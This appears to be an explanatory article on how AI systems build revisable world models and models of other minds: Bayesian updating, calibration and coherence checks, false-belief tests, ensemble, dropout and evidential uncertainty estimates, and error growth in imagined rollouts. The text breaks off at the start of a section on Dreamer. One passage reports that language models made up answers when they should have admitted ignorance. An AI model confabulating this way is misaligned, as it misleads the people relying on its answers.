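# How an AI can build revisable models of the world and of other minds, and how well calibrated those models are

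## What makes a model of the world or of a mind provisional

A world model is a model, learned from data or written by hand, that predicts what will happen next, usually given an action. A robot has one if it can predict that a cup pushed past the edge of a table will fall. AI researchers want such models because they let an agent try out actions in simulation before taking them. They also want agents to model people, since much of what happens next depends on what people believe and want. Both kinds of model rest on limited evidence and will sometimes be wrong, so the agent needs to know how far to trust each one and how to revise it.

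### World models

Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to a time before AI was a field. In 1943, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there and pick the best. Early AI programs used hand-written models of toy settings, such as a table with blocks on it, but nobody managed to scale them up. By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on such models, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the idea because they could learn the model from experience.

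In a survey of the field, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define the modern version as a probability distribution, which in simplified notation is:

$$P(s', o', r \mid s, a)$$

Here $s$ is the state, a summary of everything about the present that matters for the future, and $a$ is the action. The model uses both to assign probabilities to the next state $s'$, the next observation $o'$ (such as a camera image) and the reward $r$. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model that produce these probabilities. An agent that cannot see everything has to infer $s$ from its past observations and actions, so even its account of the present is a guess. Some researchers use the term "world model" only for this kind of step-by-step predictor, while others use it for any general simulator that can also estimate what would have happened under different conditions.

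A model can predict well without being revisable. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which researchers at Harvard and MIT studied a language model trained to give directions in Manhattan. Its directions were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. With a consistent street map, the system could have deleted the blocked streets and found another route. Instead it had a patchwork of local rules, with no single place to record that a street was closed. A revisable model should change to match small changes in the world, such as these closures. The experiment covered one network, in 2025 or earlier, and does not settle what today's models contain.

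### Several hypotheses, a probability for each, and a rule

A provisional model is one that an agent holds as one of several possibilities, with a stated degree of confidence, and open to change by evidence. So the agent needs a list of hypotheses, a probability for each, and a rule for changing those probabilities. The standard rule is Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

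$P(h)$ is the prior, the probability of hypothesis $h$ before seeing the evidence $e$. $P(e \mid h)$ is the likelihood, the probability of $e$ if $h$ were true. $P(h \mid e)$ is the posterior, the probability of $h$ after seeing $e$. The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses and makes their posteriors add up to 1.

Suppose an object is in box A or box B, with probability 0.5 each. A sensor fires 80% of the time if the object is in B and 30% of the time if it is in A. The sensor fires. For B, the prior times the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and for A it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The probability of B is now 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 0.73.

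The same numbers give a forecast of the next reading. If the object is in B (0.73) the sensor fires with probability 0.8, and if it is in A (0.27) with probability 0.3, which averages to 0.66. Statisticians call this average over hypotheses the posterior predictive. If each reading depends only on where the object is, the sequence can go like this:

| Readings so far | Probability of B | Forecast that the next reading fires |
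|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Fires | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Fires, fires | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Fires, does not fire | 0.43 | 0.52 |

In the last row, a single contrary reading has taken B from clear favourite to slightly less likely than A. A missed firing is stronger evidence here than a firing, because it is 3.5 times as likely under A as under B (0.7 to 0.2), while a firing is only about 2.7 times as likely under B as under A (0.8 to 0.3).

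The agent needs the probability, not just its best guess, to choose an action. Suppose opening the right box earns 10, opening the wrong one loses 20, and leaving both shut earns nothing. At a probability of 0.5, opening B loses 5 on average. At 0.73 it gains about 1.8, so the agent should open B after one firing. At 0.43 it should leave both boxes shut. In the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) proves that, in general, if an agent maximises its average payoff and knows how its observations arise, the posterior is all it needs from an observation. An agent that cares more about avoiding bad outcomes than about its average payoff can work from a set of states that contains the true one with high enough probability.

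Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses on the agent's list, so it can mislead the agent when the true one is missing. Suppose someone has taken the object away, so both boxes are empty, and the sensor almost never fires. Each missed firing multiplies the odds on A by 3.5. After ten of them, the agent has applied the rule correctly and gives A odds of about 276,000 to 1. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, an introduction to the subject, call doubt about whether the right kind of hypothesis is on the list "model uncertainty", and doubt about which listed hypothesis is best "approximation uncertainty". The calculation above handles only approximation uncertainty.

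### Two reasons for a forecast of 50%

The sensible forecast for heads is 0.5 both for a coin known to be fair and for an untossed coin that may be bent. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the forecast for the fair coin stays at 0.5, while the forecast for the other rises to 11/12, assuming every possible bias was equally likely beforehand.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself and could not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. Both kinds of uncertainty can also be present in the same forecast. A forecaster may be very sure that the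 chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate could easily change.

The difference matters when the agent can wait, decline to act, or gather more information. For example, test tosses can help it predict the unknown coin but not the fair one. If the agent must act at once, the difference may not matter, and some Bayesians argue that a single probability is all anyone needs.

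However, whether more data reduces an agent's ignorance depends on which data it can collect. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a system whose training examples all come from one region, where the labels are fair coin tosses. In a second region, a hidden bit determines the label. After a million more examples from the first region, the system still assigns 50% to each possible label in the second, but a single example from the second region would remove all doubt. Similarly, an agent can't learn what somebody in the next room thinks is in a box by taking more sensor readings from the box.

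### Calibration, accuracy and coherence

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often events happen. Of 100 events given a probability of 0.6, about 60 should happen. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that calibration determines how many of the events will happen, but not which ones.

Three agents watch the boxes over many rounds and get one sensor reading per round. The first ignores the sensor and always gives B a probability of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated but useless. The second applies Bayes' rule and gives B 0.73 when the sensor fires and 0.22 when it does not. It is also calibrated, and its best guess is right 75% of the time. The third makes the same guesses, so it is right equally often, but it gives B 0.99 or 0.01. The events it rates at 99% happen only 73% of the time, so anyone who bet at those odds would lose money.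 Simeone notes that any predictor that ignores its observations and always reports the overall frequencies satisfies the definition of calibration. Psychologists therefore also measure whether a judge is more confident when right than when wrong, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as metacognitive sensitivity. The first agent has no metacognitive sensitivity because its confidence never changes.

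A system's beliefs are coherent if they agree with one another and with the rules of probability, whether or not they match the world. An agent that gives B a probability of 0.73 and accepts the sensor's two firing rates should give another firing a probability of 0.66. If it answers 0.55 when asked directly, it is incoherent, and an observer can tell without opening a box. An agent can also be coherent but wrong about the world. If it has the sensor's two rates the wrong way round, it will give A a probability of 0.73 after a firing, and all its numbers will still agree with each other.

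Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran this kind of check on seven frontier language models. Each model read a short set of records, such as an inspection log, and then estimated in separate calls how likely the event was, how likely each hidden cause was, and how likely the event was given each cause. The direct estimate of the event should equal the average of the estimates given each cause, weighted by how likely each cause is. The gap between the two averaged 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, it was 0.37 in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), or roughly nine percentage points for probabilities near 50%. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors against the true probability. Some of this correlation is inevitable, since two different estimates of one quantity cannot both be right, but it also means the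 check can flag a doubtful answer without an answer key.

### Why another mind needs its own model

The example can be extended with a person, Anna, who put the object in box A and left the room. Someone may have moved it since. After one firing of the sensor, the agent assigns a probability of 0.73 to the object being in B. It also assigns 0.95 to Anna believing the object is in A, because it watched her put it there. It estimates that Anna would put her own confidence at about 70%, because people often move things in that room.

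What is true, what Anna believes and how sure she is are different things, and different evidence bears on each. Another firing that Anna cannot hear should raise the agent's probability that the object is in B but leave its model of her unchanged. If Anna walks back in and goes straight to B, the agent should doubt its 0.95. If she goes to A but hesitates, it should lower its estimate of her confidence. An agent that modeled only the boxes would predict that she will look in B, where the object probably is, and would probably be wrong.

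Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to an agent and to predict its behaviour from them. The term comes from a 1978 article by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. The standard test, introduced by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner in 1983, uses a false belief so that a child who simply reports the facts will give the wrong answer. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) describes the best-known version. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and a second doll moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. The experimenter also asks two control questions, about where the marble is now and where it was at first, to check that the child has followed the story.

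Every child answered the control questions correctly. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing children, averaging about four and a half years old, passed both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Only four of the 20 autistic children passed, and the other 16 pointed to where the marble really was. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children everywhere go from consistently failing such tests to consistently passing them, typically in the preschool years, while claims that infants understand false beliefs remain contentious and the case that apes do is doubtful.

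Passing a false-belief test may not show that a child understands false beliefs. Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021) reports research in which children did not pass reliably until age six or seven when the story had more than two hiding places. With only two, a child can pass without any idea of what Sally believes, by reasoning that she did not see the move, so she will get it wrong and pick the other place. The 1985 experiment partly guarded against this by adding a third location in its second trial, and most of the children still passed. In either version, the child only has to pick one place where Sally will look. The test does not measure how sure Sally is, which an agent working with Anna would need to know.

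### Learning to revise

In the box example, somebody supplied the hypotheses and the firing rates, and Bayes' rule was used to calculate the probabilities. But nobody can write down every hypothesis about Anna, or the exact probability of each thing she might do under each hypothesis. One way around this is meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one from few observations. A developer could generate a hundred thousand box problems, each with a different sensor, show the network a few readings from each along with the object's true location, and score its forecast of the next case. The developer then freezes the network's weights and tests it on a new sensor. If training has worked, the network adapts using only the examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. Under the right conditions, its forecasts come close to those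 of Bayes' rule, even though nobody programmed the rule in.

### Why anyone wants the combination

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), an opinion piece in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, makes a broad case for machines that can do all this. It starts from problems that resist calculation because values conflict, the situation lies far outside experience, or no one can list the possible outcomes. People approach these problems with rules of thumb, causal stories and formal methods, which often give conflicting advice. They therefore need strategies for choosing among these approaches, noticing missing information and checking that the result is sane. The paper calls these strategies metacognitive. They include perspective-seeking and intellectual humility, which means awareness of what one does and does not know. In one of the paper's examples, a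 leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

Johnson and colleagues argue that AI systems are weak at metacognition, and that this weakness underlies their failures in robustness, explainability, cooperation and safety. Their article has no experiments of its own to support the causal claim. Supporting it would require improving a system's metacognition and finding that the other failures decreased. The evidence for the weakness itself comes from studies by others, mostly from 2024 and 2025, in which language models made up answers when they should have admitted ignorance and misjudged the strength of their evidence. Johnson and colleagues also cite contrary results, such as models that can monitor some of their own internal activity.

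Those measurements are becoming outdated. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey from July, still rates models' metacognitive sensitivity as generally weak to moderate, and it cites evidence that long reasoning can worsen self-assessment while improving answers. The deficit looks real, but it can change from one model to the next. The survey describes a study in which GPT-5 could report on its own decision processes about as well as people can, which the earlier GPT-4o could not.

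Johnson and colleagues would not accept that good calibration is all there is to wisdom. They regard tests of confidence as tractable but narrow, and in some of their hard cases nobody can list the hypotheses, as with the agent that has two empty boxes. Still, a system can show little humility if it cannot state its doubt about what a box contains or keep Anna's belief separate from its own.

A developer builds such a system in stages. The first is a world model that estimates its own epistemic uncertainty, often from the disagreement among an ensemble of models trained for the same job. The system then has to carry that uncertainty through long chains of imagined steps, in which each prediction becomes the input to the next. Next, the developer trains the system to revise its beliefs from few observations, then tests whether the revisions are coherent and whether the stated confidence matches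 the facts. Modelling people comes after that. The system has to infer an agent's goals and beliefs from what it does, learn to recognise kinds of agent from experience with many of them, and keep several hypotheses open about what a user wants. The last and hardest stages are using a language model to stand in for people in general and predicting what one particular person believes or will do. Mistakes carry forward through these stages, because a guess about what Anna believes depends on a guess about what she has seen.

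## Choosing a way to estimate what the model does not know

A neural network trained in the usual way gives one forecast per input, and a forecast of 50% can reflect either chance or the model's ignorance. To tell these apart, a developer needs a spread of plausible forecasts for the same input, where a wide spread is a sign of ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. Developers mostly get the spread from ensembles, dropout, approximate Bayesian networks or evidential heads. These methods differ in how much computation they need and in the assumptions that must hold for a wide spread to indicate ignorance.

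### Ensembles

To build an ensemble, the developer trains several models for the same job, starting each from different random weights and often giving each a different random sample of the data. At prediction time, the developer gives every model the same state and action and measures how much their predictions differ. Training and running five separate models takes about five times as much computation as one. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) reduces this computation in a world model for a simulated walking robot by using five small prediction heads that share one large network.

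Disagreement among ensemble members measures ignorance only if the members converge on familiar inputs as data grows and keep disagreeing about unfamiliar ones. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) spell out this assumption in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* The disagreement is not guaranteed, because members with the same design and similar training data can all make the same wrong guess about a state they have never encountered.

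Each member can also forecast noise, by giving a variance as well as a mean. Suppose there are $M$ members, and member $k$ predicts the next value $y$ with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. Pick a member at random and draw $y$ from its forecast. The variance of $y$ is the average of $y^2$ minus the square of the average of $y$. For member $k$, the average of $y^2$ is $\sigma_k^2 + \mu_k^2$. Averaging over the members and writing $\bar\mu$ for the average of their means gives:

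$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_k (\sigma_k^2 + \mu_k^2) - \bar\mu^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_k \sigma_k^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

So the total variance is the variance of the members' means plus the mean of their variances. Here are two ensembles of three members, both with an average forecast of 2.0:

| Members' means | Variance of each member | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
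|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 0.25 | 0.027 | 0.25 | 0.277 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.04 | 2.67 | 0.04 | 2.71 |

In the first ensemble, the squared distances of the means from 2.0 are 0.04, 0 and 0.04, which average 0.027. Noise makes up about 90% of the total variance, so more data of the same kind would hardly reduce the forecast's uncertainty. In the second, the squared distances are 4, 0 and 4. Each member is confident, but their means are far apart, so almost all the variance is epistemic.

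Some uses need only the total uncertainty. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) gives this split for an ensemble world model, then weights each imagined transition by 1/(σ + 1), where σ is the total standard deviation. The total is enough here because an agent learns little from a very noisy transition, whatever the source of the noise. The two forecasts above would get weights of 0.66 and 0.38.

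For yes-or-no predictions, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50% forecast and 0 for a certain one:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The epistemic part of the uncertainty is the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the members' forecasts. It measures how much seeing the outcome would reveal, on average, about which member is right. If two members forecast 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each forecast alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the epistemic part is 0.53 bits. If both members forecast 0.5, the average and each forecast have an entropy of 1 bit, so the epistemic part is 0 and the outcome would reveal nothing about which member is right.

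### Dropout and Bayesian networks

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not rely on only a few of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input through the network several times, and treat the variance of the answers as epistemic uncertainty. They train only one network, but each prediction takes several passes (Zymla and colleagues used ten). The justification is a 2016 argument by Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani that the randomly thinned networks approximate samples from a Bayesian posterior. The variance therefore measures epistemic uncertainty only if the thinned networks resemble the range of networks that the data leaves plausible.

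The developer has to choose the dropout rate, and the measured uncertainty depends on it. After a warm-up period, Zymla and colleagues recorded the typical uncertainty of forecasts two steps ahead. On the same data, it rose more than fourfold, from 0.083 at a dropout rate of 0.1 to 0.179 at 0.4 and 0.385 at 0.8. Some of this rise may be real, since a network with 80% of its units off probably learns less.

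A Bayesian network in this sense applies Bayes' rule to the network's weights. The hypotheses are all the possible settings of the weights, $\psi$. The developer chooses a prior over them, updates it on the training data $D$, and averages the forecasts:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \psi)\, p(\psi \mid D)\, d\psi$$

This is the posterior predictive from the box example, with an enormous list of hypotheses. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Variational inference, a common approximation, fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, such as one with a separate mean and spread for each weight. To make a prediction, the developer draws several sets of weights from this distribution, runs the input through each and applies the variance or entropy split to the outputs. Shen and colleagues describe an ensemble as the same integral, with retraining from different random seeds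 in place of the posterior.

A Bayesian estimate of uncertainty reflects what the model does not know if the prior is sensible and the approximation to the posterior is close. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) lists the often arbitrary choice of prior and the amount of computation required among the drawbacks of Bayesian methods. The prior matters most when observations are few, as they usually are when an agent tries to work out what one person thinks.

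### Evidential heads

An evidential head lets a single network estimate its own uncertainty in one pass. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) traces the method for classification to a 2018 paper by Sensoy and colleagues. The head outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. With two outcomes, as in a coin toss, it describes how plausible each possible bias of the coin is.

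For each of $K$ outcomes the head gives an amount of evidence, $e_i$, which is zero or more. The total evidence is $S$, and $W$ is the weight of the prior, spread equally over the outcomes. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, write the doubt $u$ and the forecast $P_i$ as:

$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}, \qquad P_i = \frac{e_i + W/K}{W+S}$$

With two outcomes and $W = 2$, the prior treats every bias of a coin as equally likely. Before any tosses, the forecast for heads is 0.5 and the doubt is 1. After ten heads in a row, the forecast is 11/12, as in the earlier coin example, and the doubt is 2/12, or 0.17. After 99 heads and 99 tails, the forecast is back at 0.5 but the doubt is only 0.01. (Some papers include the prior in $S$ and write $u = W/S$.)

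With a coin, $S$ is the number of tosses. In an evidential head, the network instead computes $S$ from the input, as it does any other output. The doubt therefore measures ignorance only if training has made $S$ large where the network had relevant training data and small elsewhere.

### Why a loss on outcomes does not teach doubt

Developers usually train these heads on outcomes alone. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that this cannot work as intended. An ordinary network can learn probabilities because outcomes are samples from the true probabilities, and a well-chosen loss is lowest on average when the network reports those probabilities. But the training data contains no samples of how uncertain the network should be about them.

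The problem is easy to see with squared error. Let $y$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let the head output a distribution $Q$ over the coin's bias $\theta$, with mean $\bar\theta$. A common loss averages the squared error over $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\big[(y-\theta)^2\big] = (y-\bar\theta)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_Q(\theta)$$

The spread of $Q$ adds to the loss, so a distribution with no spread always scores best. Suppose the data is one head and one tail. Treating every bias as equally likely gives an average loss of 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333, while certainty that the coin is fair gives 0.25. Two tosses cannot justify that certainty, but it lowers the loss by the same 0.083 as it would after two million evenly split tosses.

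Developers therefore add a penalty, with a weight λ, for moving away from the flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues simulated tosses of a fair coin and computed which distribution had the lowest penalised loss. Its average entropy, on a scale where 0 is certainty and 9.97 is complete ignorance, was:

| Penalty weight λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
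| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

With the three larger penalties, doubt falls as the number of tosses grows, but its level depends on the developer's choice of λ. A thousand tosses with a penalty of 0.1 give the same reading as a hundred thousand with a penalty of 10, so no one could tell from the reading alone how many tosses produced it.

Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs by Bengs and colleagues, which treat the entropy of a single point as zero when it should be minus infinity. They reached a similar conclusion by another route. In the usual training of a network, the penalty applies to every example, so more examples do not outweigh it. For several common losses, they proved that a flexible enough network with unlimited data should output these Dirichlet parameters (evidence plus prior):

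$$\alpha(x) = 1 + \frac{\eta(x)}{\lambda}$$

Here $\eta(x)$ is the list of true probabilities for input $x$. The formula does not include the number of training examples. For two equally likely outcomes, a penalty of 0.01 makes both parameters 51 and gives a doubt of 0.02, while a penalty of 0.1 makes both parameters 6 and gives a doubt of 0.17. When Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on real datasets of increasing size, accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

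Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared evidential heads with a direct measurement of how much a forecast depends on the training sample. They drew 100 fresh training sets from a known source, trained an ordinary network on each, and used the spread of the 100 forecasts as the reference. One common type of evidential loss gave almost no spread without a penalty. Adding a penalty widened the spread, but it was still far from the reference, especially where there was no training data. Another type of loss could give very different spreads when they retrained on the same data. None of the penalty weights they tried, from 0 to 0.5, removed the mismatch.

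In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman looked for a loss that would reward a model for reporting its epistemic uncertainty truthfully, as ordinary losses do for probabilities. According to Jürgens and colleagues, the paper showed that existing losses do not do this. Wen and colleagues, who use evidential uncertainty in their Lucid World Model, ran into the same problem. Their prediction loss is the same across a range of uncertainty levels, so the penalty alone determines the total evidence.

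### Replies to the objection

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) defend evidential heads by reinterpreting their output. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, they show that the calculation is a form of Bayesian updating in which the network supplies "pseudo-counts" in place of real observations and the penalty sets how strongly each one counts. They interpret $u$ as measuring uncertainty about the outcome probabilities for one fixed network, but not uncertainty about the network's weights. They accept that $u$ does not shrink to zero with unlimited data. This interpretation makes $u$ consistent with Bayesian theory, but does not guarantee that the pseudo-counts match the amount of relevant experience.

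Others treat the output as a rule of thumb. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), on predicting which search results people click, acknowledges that its training does not in theory lead to the right amount of doubt. It uses a penalty and early stopping to keep the spread from collapsing, and calls the result a useful proxy. That defence is reasonable if the user only needs to rank cases by how doubtful they are, but it would not justify reading a doubt of 0.17 as a quantity with a fixed meaning.

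Hayta and colleagues give another reason to think that these heads offer only ranking. They replaced the evidential loss with simpler losses that depend only on the average forecast, and showed that an ordinary classifier belongs to the same family. On a dataset of spoken commands, the simpler versions were about as accurate and about as good at picking out doubtful cases to leave unanswered. If an ordinary classifier does as well, the evidential loss probably added little information about what the model does not know, at least on that dataset.

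The most constructive response is to change the training data. Shen and colleagues trained several networks on different random subsets of the data, then trained a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This gave the evidential network examples of disagreement to learn from, which outcomes alone do not provide. Its epistemic uncertainty fell as the amount of data grew, as it should. The developer still has to train all the original networks, but each prediction then takes only one pass through the evidential network.

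### Is the split itself well defined?

Researchers dispute how to measure epistemic uncertainty, and some also doubt that the division into epistemic and aleatoric makes sense. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss. Someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so part of the apparent randomness is ignorance. On this view, the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is clear only once one has fixed a model. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) adds that measuring one more feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty and increase epistemic uncertainty. The extra feature separates cases that used to look alike, but leaves less data on each kind of case.

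Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the fullest case against the split. They argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities, including the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, and the uncertainty a model would have left after unlimited data. These need not be equal. How much uncertainty more data would remove depends on the decision at stake, the learning method and the source of the new data. Young's two-region example in the previous section fits this argument, because the result depended on where the new data came from.

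The entropy split can mislead because it assumes that one of the members is correct. For the two members that forecast 0.9 and 0.1, it counts 0.53 of the 1 bit of total uncertainty as epistemic. That is correct if one of them is right, because learning which one would leave 0.47 bits. But if the outcome is in fact certain, enough data could remove the whole bit, and if the true probability is 0.5, no amount of data would remove any of it.

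Bickford Smith and colleagues tested such estimates on models simple enough for exact Bayesian updating. The estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove could be far off when the model had seen few observations, and improved as it saw more. Yet even so, it was useful for choosing which data to collect next, and worked better than total entropy. They suggest that it tracks how much the next observation will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, rather than the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They would replace the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty with an estimate of how much a specified batch of new data would reduce the uncertainty that matters for a given decision.

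Some evidence also suggests that the two estimates overlap in practice. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites an experiment with an ensemble of image classifiers. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates did about equally well at detecting unfamiliar images and at predicting disagreement among human labellers. One reason is that each classifier tends to give flatter probabilities for unfamiliar images, which raises the average entropy and therefore the aleatoric estimate.

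Defenders of the split reply that its meaning is clear once the available inputs are fixed. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities given those inputs, and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of those probabilities. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, calls the distinction key for AI but acknowledges doubts that the two parts can be cleanly separated in large models. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, propose new measures of both. Hüllermeier also criticized evidential training, so a researcher can reject that way of learning epistemic uncertainty and still keep the concept.

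The best argument on this side is a proof that data can sometimes identify the split. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows how to guarantee that the aleatoric estimate is right on average, given several independent labels for each input. Suppose a predictor cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of case, whose true probabilities of "yes" are 0.9 and 0.1. Half of all labels will be "yes", as if every case were a coin toss, so one label per case cannot reveal the split. But two labels for the same case will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% for coin tosses.

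This answers the claim that the split is meaningless, but only where such labels exist. Several people can label the same photograph, but a robot seldom meets exactly the same moment twice outside a simulator, and nobody can rerun Anna's return to the room. For most world models, the epistemic number is an estimate that depends on the chosen inputs, model and data source, and a developer should state these when reporting it.

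### What speaks for each method in practice

For a world model, an ensemble with a shared network is a sensible first choice. Zymla and colleagues used estimated uncertainty to decide when to cut short an imagined sequence during training. Compared with a fixed length of 32 steps, the ensemble reduced the computation spent on imagined sequences by 72% and the error of forecasts 160 steps ahead from 0.429 to 0.389. A fixed length of eight steps reduced computation by 66%, so most of the reduction did not require an uncertainty estimate, but the long-range error rose to 0.458. With dropout, the method clearly worked as intended only at the highest rate, 0.8. Zymla and colleagues preferred the ensemble because it has no dropout rate to choose.

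WIMLE solved 8 of 14 simulated humanoid tasks, while two strong competitors solved 4 and 5. This is also encouraging, but the competitors were different learning methods, so the comparison does not show that ensembles estimate uncertainty better than the alternatives.

Dropout suits a developer who can train only one network and already uses dropout in it. The extra passes may not improve the uncertainty estimate much. Hayta and colleagues cite a 2023 study of text classification in which an ordinary classifier's confidence was competitive with dropout. They also cite a large 2019 study in which ordinary confidence became misleading when the data changed, so relying on it is risky for an agent that will meet new situations. A Bayesian network makes its prior explicit, which is valuable when data is scarce and someone has real prior knowledge to include. It loses much of that advantage if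 the prior is arbitrary or the approximation is crude.

Evidential heads need the least compute to run and can be good at flagging unfamiliar inputs. In tests on small images with penalties from 0.0001 to 0.1, Shen and colleagues found that smaller penalties always improved detection. By their formula, with ten classes and a penalty of 0.0001, the estimated uncertainty for familiar images should be about 0.001, no matter how few of them the network was trained on. A head tuned this way may rank inputs well, but its estimated uncertainty is useless as a measure of how much the network has learned. Evidential networks trained to copy several other networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images and identifying wrong answers, most clearly on the dataset with 100 classes.

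A developer can check any of these methods by training the model on a tenth of the data and then on all of it, leaving out one kind of situation both times. With more data, the reported epistemic uncertainty should fall on familiar inputs and stay high in the situation left out. If it barely changes on familiar inputs, as with the evidential networks that Shen and colleagues tested, it probably reflects a setting the developer chose.

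## Tracking and using doubt over long imagined sequences

The methods in the previous section estimate how far to trust a single prediction, but planning requires a chain of predictions. The agent predicts the next state, feeds that prediction back into the world model as if it were real, and repeats this perhaps 15 or 50 times. Researchers call the resulting sequence a rollout. Every step after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong, so errors can compound.

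How fast they compound depends on what each step does to the error it inherits. Suppose each step adds a new error of 0.01 and multiplies the existing error by $L$. After $n$ steps the total error is:

$$e_n = 0.01\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1})$$

With $L = 0.9$, old errors shrink and the total after 50 steps is 0.10. With $L = 1$ the total is 0.50, and with $L = 1.1$ it is 11.6, more than a thousand times the error of one step. All three models would score equally well on a test of single steps.

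A developer can test a whole rollout by replaying recorded actions through the model and comparing each imagined step with what happened. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), on autonomous driving, did this with 512 recorded sequences. Errors in the imagined state and reward both grew with rollout depth, and rollouts of moderate length were the most useful for training. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replayed 100-step sequences of robot actions. In several of these, one common type of model began to deviate substantially from the real sequence at about step 50, while models trained with their own predictions fed back as input stayed closer to it.

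An agent can do well at a task even when its rollouts are inaccurate. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three well-known world models on simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Some agents earned high rewards even though their rollouts went wrong within a few steps. One of these agents, TD-MPC2, also has a learned policy and learned estimates of future reward. When the researchers removed these and planned with the model's predictions alone, its reward fell sharply on two of the three tasks with camera input, because the removed parts had been compensating for a poor world model.

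### How a Dreamer-type model imagines a future

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn from camera images. Its world model, a recurrent state-space model, compresses what the agent has seen into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. Two learned parts produce the next latent state $z_t$:

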